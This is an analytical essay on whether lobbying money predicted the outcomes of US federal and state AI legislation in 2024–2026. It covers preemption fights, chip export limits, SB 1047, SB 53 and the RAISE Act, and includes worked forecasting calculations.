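Lobbying reports are least useful at the end of a Congress, when many bills pass. In early December 2026, the newest quarterly reports cover lobbying up to 30 September. Reports for October through December are due on 20 January 2027, more than two weeks after this Congress ends. By then every bill they list will have become law or expired, apart from any still awaiting the President's signature.

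Quarterly totals also don't show when in the quarter the lobbying happened. The Senate vote on the CLARITY Act, the crypto industry's main bill, failed on 15 September. Lobbying reports for that quarter were due on 20 October, 35 days after the vote, and they combined the eleven weeks before it with the two weeks after. A crypto company's higher total could reflect a last effort to win votes or an attempt to revive the bill afterwards.

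New registrations are due within 45 days, so they appear a little sooner. They can show that a company has hired lobbyists, but usually only in broad terms.

### Lobbying after a bill becomes law

*Ex Post Lobbying* (Hye Young You, 2017) found that much of the lobbying on enacted bills takes place after they become law. Federal agencies still have to write the detailed rules that put a law into effect, and companies try to influence those rules. The companies' lobbying reports can still name the original bill.

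Lobbying that takes place after a bill becomes law can make lobbying seem to predict passage when it doesn't. Suppose that ten organisations lobby on each of two bills before Congress votes. One becomes law, and 15 more organisations then lobby agencies about how to apply it, while lobbying on the failed bill stops. A researcher who later downloads all the reports will find 25 organisations that lobbied on the law and ten that lobbied on the failed bill, although each bill had ten before the vote.

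A forecasting model trained on these totals would associate heavy lobbying with passage. It would do badly on pending bills, because their totals don't yet include any lobbying after enactment. The error could be large for a law that gives agencies a lot of discretion, as an AI safety law might.

Cutting off the data at enactment wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a bill's earlier progress, such as a committee vote, can also attract lobbying. Bills that became law had more time to attract it than those that died early.

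### Which bills attract lobbying

Lobbyists choose which bills to work on, and their choices are partly predictable. Slobozhan and colleagues could usually tell from a bill's text whether it had been lobbied. A long bill on drug prices, for example, would probably attract lobbyists whether or not it was likely to pass.

A forecast that already uses the bill's text, as Nay's does, may therefore include part of what the lobbying data would add. The useful information is in lobbying beyond what the text predicts. If a model predicts that 20 organisations will lobby on a major AI bill, finding 20 adds nothing, but finding 20 on a technical bill that would normally attract two might mean that lobbyists know something that isn't yet public.

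Lobbying is concentrated on a few issues, which also limits what a forecaster can learn about a single bill from the total. If the 99 AI bills in POGO's article followed the pattern Baumgartner and Leech found, about five would attract almost half of the lobbying, while about 50 would share less than 3 percent. Those five bills alone could raise total AI lobbying by a third.

Percentage changes mean little for bills that few organisations lobby on. If two organisations name a bill in one quarter and four do in the next, the count has doubled, but the two new ones might be clients of one lobbying firm that reuses its list of bills. The counts are steadier for the most heavily lobbied bills, but that lobbying often comes from both supporters and opponents.

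### An illustrative calculation

Nobody seems to have measured how much more often reported lobbying jumps on bills that later pass than on bills that fail, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 40 of 1,000 bills become law, a base rate of 4 percent. Reported lobbying jumps on 24 of those 40 (60 percent) and on 192 of the 960 that fail (20 percent). The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3.

To update the forecast, we convert 4 percent into odds, multiply by 3 and convert back:

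odds = (0.04 / 0.96) × 3 = 0.125

probability = 0.125 / 1.125 = 11 percent

A jump in reported lobbying nearly triples the forecast chance of passage, but eight of every nine bills with a jump still fail. If the starting chance were 2 percent, which is closer to the recent rate for federal bills, the forecast would rise to about 6 percent.

Now suppose that the forecaster also knows which bills a committee has approved.

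| Bills | Number | Became law | Had a jump in lobbying | Share of those with a jump that became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bills | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 216 | 24 of 216 (11%) |
| Approved by a committee | 100 | 30 (30%) | 64 | 22 of 64 (34%) |
| Not approved | 900 | 10 (1.1%) | 152 | 2 of 152 (1.3%) |

Among the bills approved by a committee, lobbying jumped on 22 of the 30 that became law (73 percent) and 42 of the 70 that failed (60 percent). The likelihood ratio is now only 1.2, and about the same for bills that no committee approved. A jump in lobbying raises the forecast for an approved bill from 30 to 34 percent.

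The ratio shrinks because jumps in lobbying and passage are both more common among bills that a committee has approved. Most of the original ratio of 3 arose because lobbying jumped on 64 percent of the approved bills but only 17 percent of the others. Once the forecaster knows about the approval, the 30 percent already accounts for that part of the signal.

Someone who kept using the ratio of 3 would raise the forecast for an approved bill from 30 to 56 percent. Ignoring the lobbying would be a much smaller mistake, leaving the forecast 4 points too low.

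The jump would be more useful if it became public before the committee acted. In this example, committees approved 30 percent of the bills with a jump and 5 percent of those without one, so a jump seen before the vote could be a good sign that a bill would soon advance. But if lobbying jumped in April because of a markup planned for May, the report would come out about two months after the committee voted.

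## Did the money predict the fate of AI bills in Congress?

Money was a poor predictor of how the best-known federal fights over AI turned out in 2025 and 2026. The largest technology companies asked Congress twice to override state AI laws and failed both times. Nvidia opposed limits on chip exports, and Congress dropped them from one year's defense bill, but by early December 2026 Congress seemed likely to put stricter limits in the next one.

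The table covers six proposals. The third column gives the result a forecaster would have expected from the total lobbying budgets of the companies known to be on each side. Those budgets cover all of a company's lobbying, not just its work on the proposal in question.

| Proposal | Side with the larger budgets | Forecast from money | Status on 5 December 2026 | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
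| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | In favour | Pass | Senate removed it, 99–1 | Republican opponents in a closely divided Senate |
| Preemption in the defense bill, 2025 | In favour | Pass | Negotiators left it out | Opposition in both parties |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft and FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently no floor vote | Dispute over state laws, and little time |
| GAIN AI Act on chip exports, 2025 | Industry divided | Fail, judging by Nvidia alone | Negotiators left it out | White House opposition |
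| Three chip export bills, 2026 | Industry divided | Fail, judging by Nvidia alone | Leaders agreed to add them to the defense bill, but no final vote yet | Scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | In favour | Pass | Law | Support from both parties and the President |

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI, without replacing them with federal rules. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. Because it was a reconciliation bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

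Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The 11 big technology companies in Sludge's count together spent an average of about $26 million a quarter on lobbying in 2025, while Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter.

That comparison leaves out the governors and attorneys general. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts contacts that public officials make as part of their jobs, so a letter from 17 governors adds nothing to their side's reported total. Yet Republican senators probably cared more about the views of Republican governors than about another few million dollars of corporate lobbying.

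A forecaster relying on money would have expected the moratorium to survive, but so would one relying on the bill's progress, since the House had passed it and Republican leaders were determined to enact it. The lobbying reports for that quarter couldn't have helped either forecaster because they were due about three weeks after the Senate voted.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, which helped it meet the limits on what reconciliation bills may contain. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected. Her state has a law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew her support a day later. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

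That margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted for removal, and other supporters probably also switched once they expected to lose. Anyone who thought 99 senators opposed preemption would have underestimated its later chances.

The vote on the whole bill was much closer. Three Republicans voted against it, and it passed only because the Vice President broke a tie. One more Republican defection would have defeated the President's main legislation of the year, so leaders had a strong reason to drop any provision that might cause one. For forecasting, the number of wavering Republican senators would have been far more useful than the amount spent on lobbying.

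### Another attempt in the defense bill

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump publicly asked Congress for a single federal standard, and the advocacy arm of Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign for one. The companies that had wanted the moratorium generally still wanted preemption, so the balance of money had hardly changed, but the President now openly supported their position.

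The defense bill seemed a good vehicle for preemption, but unlike the tax bill, it needed 60 votes in the Senate, including at least seven Democrats. Many state Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, also remained opposed to preemption. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that leaders would look for another place for it, and the final text left it out.

Negotiators can drop a provision that puts a must-pass bill at risk and keep the rest of the bill. Attaching a proposal to the defense bill therefore helps most when few members object strongly enough to hold up the bill. Preemption was a bad fit because it had determined opponents in both parties.

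On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order can't repeal state laws, so the industry got much less than it had asked Congress for. But a forecaster who counts only legislation would miss this partial success and record the whole campaign as a failure. Some of the lobbying money that seemed to be behind a bill may also have gone toward the order.

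### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

By the summer of 2026, supporters of preemption were asking for less. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, for three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

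Even so, the draft would have replaced some important laws. A document from Trahan's office listed California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, part of a California law on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

In return, AI companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover the security of unreleased models and the risk that a model evades human oversight while the company uses it internally. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)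 adds that the largest developers would face audits twice a year.

The draft's combination of preemption and audits makes the lobbying money almost impossible to interpret. An AI company might like the preemption and dislike the audits, but it would list the same draft in its lobbying report either way. The draft included the national standard that Leading the Future wanted, but not the light regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported about $3.2 million in lobbying for April through June, but it's unclear how much, if any, supported the draft.

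The opposition was easier to see. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI safeguards, had begun running ads in Massachusetts earlier that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption. Tech Times reported that unions and consumer advocates objected too, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three of the six members who released it were Democrats.

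The lobbying totals would not have included most of this opposition, which took the form of advertisements and public statements. A forecaster could learn more about the draft's problems from the news on 5 June than from the lobbying reports due on 20 July.

Three days after that deadline, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, and would set national rules for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors said that uniform rules would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, so the bill still involved the dispute over preemption.

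The House was slow to act on AI bills in general. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. If those bills had the same chance as Senate bills that cleared committee in earlier Congresses, two or three would eventually become law on their own. But they had only three and a half months left, with an election in the middle, so the expected number was probably lower.

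Neither chamber appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act by early December. The bill will expire with this Congress in January unless leaders attach it to another bill. Failure would be ordinary for a bill introduced late in a Congress, with a serious dispute unresolved and 60 votes needed in the Senate. It wouldn't show that the industry's spending was ineffective, because the industry's position on the bill is so unclear.

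### Chip exports in the 2025 defense bill

The fights over chip exports are a better test of whether a rich company can block legislation. In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies such as Nvidia to offer their advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defense bill, which it approved 77 to 20 in October (Ripon Advance, *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA*, 2025).

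Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. Banks said at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). That is almost exactly Nvidia's entire lobbying budget for 2025, so it probably spent considerably less on this bill.

Microsoft and Amazon, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips for their data centers, took the opposite side and supported the bill, as did Anthropic. Microsoft alone spent about twice as much on lobbying as Nvidia in early 2026.

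The forecast depends on whose money the forecaster counts. Nvidia's lobbying budget had grown almost eightfold in a year, which suggested that the bill would fail. The combined budgets of all the companies with known positions would have suggested that it would pass. Negotiators dropped the bill in December, but someone who had predicted this from Nvidia's budget alone would have been right partly by luck.

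The White House probably mattered more than either set of companies. According to Faisal, it backed Nvidia's effort to remove the measure. That fits the study of 98 lobbying issues, in which the administration's position mattered more than resources.

The company also had success beyond the bill. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell China the H200, one of Nvidia's more powerful chips. The conditions include a 25 percent tariff, outside testing and a cap on volume (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Direct exports of the newer Blackwell chips remained illegal.

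### Chip exports in the 2026 defense bill

Banks returned in 2026 with a stronger proposal. In July he got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the next defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to include three China export measures in all. The Senate version was still only a committee bill in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with a bill that the full House had already passed.

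Nvidia and its competitor AMD responded much as Nvidia had the year before. Mills, citing Politico, reports that in September both companies stepped up their lobbying of the White House and senior Commerce officials, hoping the administration would get Congress to remove or soften the limits. Their chief executives had just attended a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi.

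At the end of September, a forecaster could reasonably have expected the limits to disappear again, based on both the spending and the record from 2025. Nvidia was spending more than in 2025, it was using a strategy that seemed to have worked before, and the President was trying to improve relations with China.

Then a scandal changed the politics. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Jensen Huang has since returned to his post and told senators he never had any sign that she might have such links.

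On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports to China. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters story, lists four bills that members were pushing that week:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where their advanced chips end up.
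- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad.

The first three are the ones leaders agreed to put in the defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He first signaled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), shortly before his committee questioned Huang.

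According to Faisal, the agreement would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access to chips in overseas data centers, so the first bill may do much of what the fourth was meant to do. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission, instead of facing an outright ban.

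Congress had not passed the package by 5 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent. He leads an advocacy group, so his estimate warrants some caution. It may also be too low, because it came out on the day Scott endorsed the measures and might not account for that. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and leaders of both chambers now want these provisions in it, which was never true of the GAIN AI Act.

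Nvidia's opposition seems to have weakened too. At the hearing, Banks remarked that Huang now said he supported the legislation. The company had less to lose by then, since it had told investors not to expect revenue from China and had stopped selling licensed H200 chips there. That week it also announced that it would require customers outside the United States to use software that can track its chips, Faisal reports.

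The lobbying reports for this quarter will probably come out after the President has signed or vetoed the defense bill. Nvidia's report will show one total for the whole quarter, even though the company may have lobbied against the limits in October and accepted them in December.

If the package passes, a forecaster should count all three bills as having passed in substance, and should count forecasts that relied on Nvidia's budget or on what had happened in 2025 as wrong.

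### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the clearest case in which the better-funded side got a new law. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it.

Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok all endorsed the bill, even though some of them would have to carry out the removals. The main critics were civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which warned that platforms would take down lawful posts to be safe. These groups spend far less on lobbying than Meta, so a forecast based on money would have been correct.

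But money added little to what a forecaster could already see. The Senate had passed the bill without objection in December 2024, too late for the House to act, and passed it again without objection in February 2025. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the President asked Congress to pass it in a March speech. The House approved it 409 to 2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

The companies may have supported the bill partly because it was likely to pass. Opposing a popular bill against sexual abuse would have damaged their reputations and probably failed. Bos's model, in which groups choose proposals they expect to win, could explain the endorsements even if lobbying had no effect on the outcome. Still, opposition from Meta might have slowed the bill, so it was useful to know that Meta didn't oppose it, which the lobbying totals couldn't show.

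### When the better-funded side wants change

In both 2025 preemption fights, the largest AI and technology companies wanted Congress to change the law, and status quo bias worked against them. States already had the power to regulate AI, so opponents only had to keep Congress from taking it away. In the GAIN AI Act fight, Nvidia was defending existing policy, so the same bias helped it.

In the study of 98 lobbying issues, a typical challenger that the administration didn't oppose had a 24 percent chance of success after two years. If each attempt at preemption had that chance, both would fail 58 percent of the time. If money had raised the chance to 50 percent, both would fail only 25 percent of the time. The two failures therefore favour the 24 percent chance over the 50 percent chance by about 2.3 to 1, and by less once we allow for how similar the attempts were.

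A forecasting score can also express the difference. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70 percent chance to the result the richer side wants, counting Nvidia as the richer side on the GAIN AI Act. Another gives every proposal a 30 percent chance of passing because most proposals fail. Their scores on the four settled proposals would be as follows.

| Forecaster | Moratorium | Preemption in defense bill | GAIN AI Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Average Brier score |
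|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the money | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Expects no change | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so forecasts based on money did worse than guessing. If we treat Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic as the richer side on the GAIN AI Act, the first forecaster's score rises to 0.39.

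I would not put much weight on the gap, though, because the two averages would have been exactly reversed if the Senate had kept the moratorium, and that vote depended on one senator's change of mind. The chip bills could also narrow the gap without helping the money forecaster, since both rules would have predicted that they would fail.

### Few cases, and all of them famous

These proposals are also far from a random sample. The table includes them because journalists wrote about them, and journalists write about bills that come close to passing or provoke a fight. Most of the 99 AI bills in POGO's count had little chance of a vote and attracted little coverage. If money works best on small provisions that nobody opposes, as the research on business lobbying suggests, the table probably omits its successes.

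The six cases are also not independent, and amount to perhaps three separate tests. Three are versions of the same campaign for preemption, and two concern the same company's exports. Negotiators decided on preemption and the GAIN AI Act within days of each other, as part of the same defense bill. The first result in each series also influenced the next. If the moratorium had become law, nobody would have needed to revive preemption in November, and Banks wrote his 2026 bill after losing in 2025.

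Recording only whether a proposal passed also misses changes to its text. Supporters of preemption first sought to block most state AI laws for ten years, then sought to block only those on model development for three years. Negotiators weakened the MATCH Act before agreeing to include it. Companies may have spent most of their money on changes like these, which could be worth billions to them even when they lose on whether a proposal passes.

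The most serious gap concerns bills that never advanced. Congress still has no general law regulating frontier developers. A company opposed to regulation would want that result, but the low base rate would also lead us to expect it without any lobbying. Of the 558 AI bills that Le and colleagues found, 14 had become law. If lobbyists had quietly stopped ten others that would have passed, the rate without lobbying would have been 4.3 percent instead of 2.5, but the count of enacted bills would still be 14.

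To detect that kind of influence, researchers would have to compare bills that companies opposed early on with similar bills they ignored. In Congress, they would first have to find out which bills those were, because the companies' own reports don't show it.

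## Did the money predict the fate of AI bills in the states?

Money was a poor predictor of whether the best-known state AI bills became law, and a somewhat better predictor of what remained in them. Technology companies and investors fought bills to regulate frontier AI developers in California and New York. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after getting much of it rewritten.

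### Why the states are a better test

State legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Congress had passed 14 AI laws in a decade, so the larger number of state laws makes it much easier to rule out chance. If 64 of 100 new state laws came from the more heavily lobbied half of the bills, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided less than one time in 250. With nine of Congress's 14 laws, which is the same share, it would do so about one time in five.

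State forecasts can also be checked sooner. Colorado's legislature, for example, meets only from January to May. In California, Democrats hold the governor's office and a supermajority in the legislature, so partisan deadlock rarely stops a bill, and the main uncertainty is often what the governor will accept.

Some states also publish groups' positions on each bill. Colorado does this for AI bills too, and it is one of the three states where recorded opposition strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. For HB25-1212, a 2025 bill on AI and public safety, Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2025) lists the ACLU of Colorado and the teachers' union AFT Colorado in favour. Colorado Capitol Watch also lists the advocacy group Encode AI in favour, the trade association TechNet and the Colorado Bankers Association against, and Apple as monitoring the bill.

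The bankers opposed the bill from 24 February and TechNet from 4 March. About two months later, the House let it die by postponing it to 9 May, when the session would already be over. One bill is weak evidence, but a federal disclosure report would not have included any of this information.

The Colorado data still need careful counting. TechNet appears in at least three rows because it had three lobbyists on the bill. Axios' *The most lobbied bills at the Colorado Capitol this session* (2026) found that more than 200 companies and organisations had hired lobbyists to track a worker safety bill, the most for any bill in 2026. That count alone doesn't show how many opposed the bill.

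### What California and New York disclose

Neither California nor New York required lobbyists to report their positions on these bills, but both states' records show things that federal ones omit.

California's lobbying reports cover advertising. Under the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), companies with lobbyists must itemise other lobbying payments of $2,500 or more and give each a code for its purpose, such as advertising, polling or grassroots campaigns. A group with no lobbyist must still file if it spends $5,000 in a quarter on activities such as newspaper advertisements that urge voters to call their legislators. Lobbying coalitions must name their members and report what each one paid.

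The list of bills is also more meaningful than in a federal report, because filers may include only those they "actively lobbied" that quarter, not those they were just monitoring. But filers don't divide the money among the bills. In the manual's sample report, for example, an imaginary association of care providers spends $116,556.96 on five bills and one regulation. The reports are due at the end of the month after each quarter, ten or eleven days later than federal ones.

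New York's lobbyists report every two months (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the legislative law*, 2026). The state's records also include lobbying contracts, which can describe the planned work in some detail. Lobbying spending in New York reached a record $377 million in 2024, according to Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Support S9557 (Mayer) / A9559 (Rajkumar)* (2026).

A proposed New York law would have required lobbyists to state their position on each bill as support, support with proposed amendments, opposition, or "opposition absent proposed amendments", according to Reinvent Albany's *New Yorkers Don’t Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). The last category would be especially useful because it would identify opponents who would accept a weaker bill. The proposal passed only the Senate in 2026, according to Reinvent Albany's *Statement on 2026 NYS Legislative Session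 and Transparency, Accountability, Corporate Subsidy Bills* (2026).

New York's data can show who pays for a campaign with a neutral name. Streetsblog (2026) reported that Citizens for Affordable Rates spent $12.7 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than any other group in the state. Uber spent $10.3 million, including $9.1 million that went to that group. Uber and the driverless-car company Waymo together spent more than $15 million and had the governor's support, but neither got everything it wanted.

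### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). CSET's *California’s Approach to AI Governance* adds that the bill required independent audits and incident reports, protected whistleblowers and created a state board to oversee frontier models.

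Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported it. In August 2024, Wiener dropped a planned state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, six more than the bill received, and California's legislature hasn't overridden one for more than four decades, so Governor Gavin Newsom's view was practically all that mattered once the bill reached him.

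Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, while the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. But he accepted that California might need its own law and promised to work with legislators and experts on another approach.

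Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July through September 2024, nearly 90 times as much as a year earlier, according to the nonprofit news site CalMatters (2024). Google's lobbying report listed more than 30 bills, so the total alone doesn't show that its lobbying led to the veto.

Payments itemised under California's rules show that Google gave $9.75 million to two groups that ran advertisements against bills to make large platforms pay for news, leaving less than $1 million for everything else. Wiener said that Google's efforts against SB 1047 were mostly online and "not a tidal wave of activity" at the Capitol. The quarterly report was not due until 31 October, a month after the veto.

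This distinction is easy to lose later. In 2026, CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* described Google's 2024 spending as $10 million "to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism", which makes the AI share sound much larger than it probably was.

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the idea of published safety plans but dropped most of what companies had disliked. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report on new models and serious safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

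The table compares the two California bills with the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed and the version that replaced it.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Vetoed | Signed | Signed on condition of changes | Law, effective 2027 |
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No | No |
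| Limits on the model | Developer must be able to shut it down | None | No release if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Incident reports | Required | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | Share of training cost | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Opponents included several technology trade groups, though it isn't clear how hard they fought. Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* says the bill survived "fierce opposition from Big Tech lobbyists", while the public broadcaster KQED titled its article *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies and had just won, so it had some reason to make the opposition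 sound strong.

SB 53 passed both houses comfortably, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. He wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) that the bill would strengthen the state's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to critical safety incidents".

### Why did Newsom veto one bill and sign the other?

Spending does not explain well why the earlier bill was vetoed and the later one signed. Google's lobbying spending fell to about $3.5 million in 2025, probably mostly because the fight over news payments had ended. Anyone who tracked only Google would still have found a perfect match between spending and outcomes, with heavy spending before the veto and lighter spending before the signature.

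CalMatters reports that Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying in California in 2025, far more than in any year since it began lobbying there in 2010. In July it also put $20 million into a committee to elect state candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. Newsom signed SB 53 two months later. OpenAI's spending hardly changed, rising from almost $140,000 to just over $155,000.

Weaker industry opposition in 2025 is a more plausible explanation. But companies probably objected less partly because the new text required less of them.

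Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which does so too. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. This suggests that the threshold was not the decisive problem. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's audits, its shutdown requirement and most of its liability, and those changes seem more important.

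The best clue for a forecaster was the working group of AI experts that Newsom announced when he vetoed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 contained both. Outsiders could see by that summer that the bill followed recommendations the governor had asked for. After Newsom signed it, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation".

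It's hard to separate the text from the process, because the process shaped the text. Two bills are also a very small sample, and Newsom's veto of AB 1064 in October 2025 shows that industry opposition could still matter. The bill would have restricted companion chatbots for children. TechNet and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had run advertisements in California that autumn. A forecast based on money would have been right about AB 1064 but wrong about SB 53, though the two decisions came within two weeks of each other.

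### The RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, started out stricter than SB 53. As introduced, it would have required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Amendments removed both provisions before the legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025. Bores's office argued that existing labor law already covered most of the whistleblower protections. The bill still prohibited developers from releasing a model that they had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

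Labor groups, some startups and investors, and Hinton supported the RAISE Act. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network had signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year and had spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other bills. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to speak for the campaign.

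Other opponents' spending is harder to determine. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include universities, also advertised against the RAISE Act. Leading the Future made Bores its first named target, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025). He later lost a congressional primary in which the group spent heavily against him.

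Transformer's article contained a good forecast. In October 2025, its sources thought Hochul was unlikely to veto the bill, especially after SB 53 had become law, but worried that she would weaken it. They expected her to sign it by early January.

Unusually, New York governors can sign a bill on the condition that legislators then pass "chapter amendments", a second bill that changes the first. Hochul's opening offer was to replace the text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). MultiState reports that she threatened a veto otherwise.

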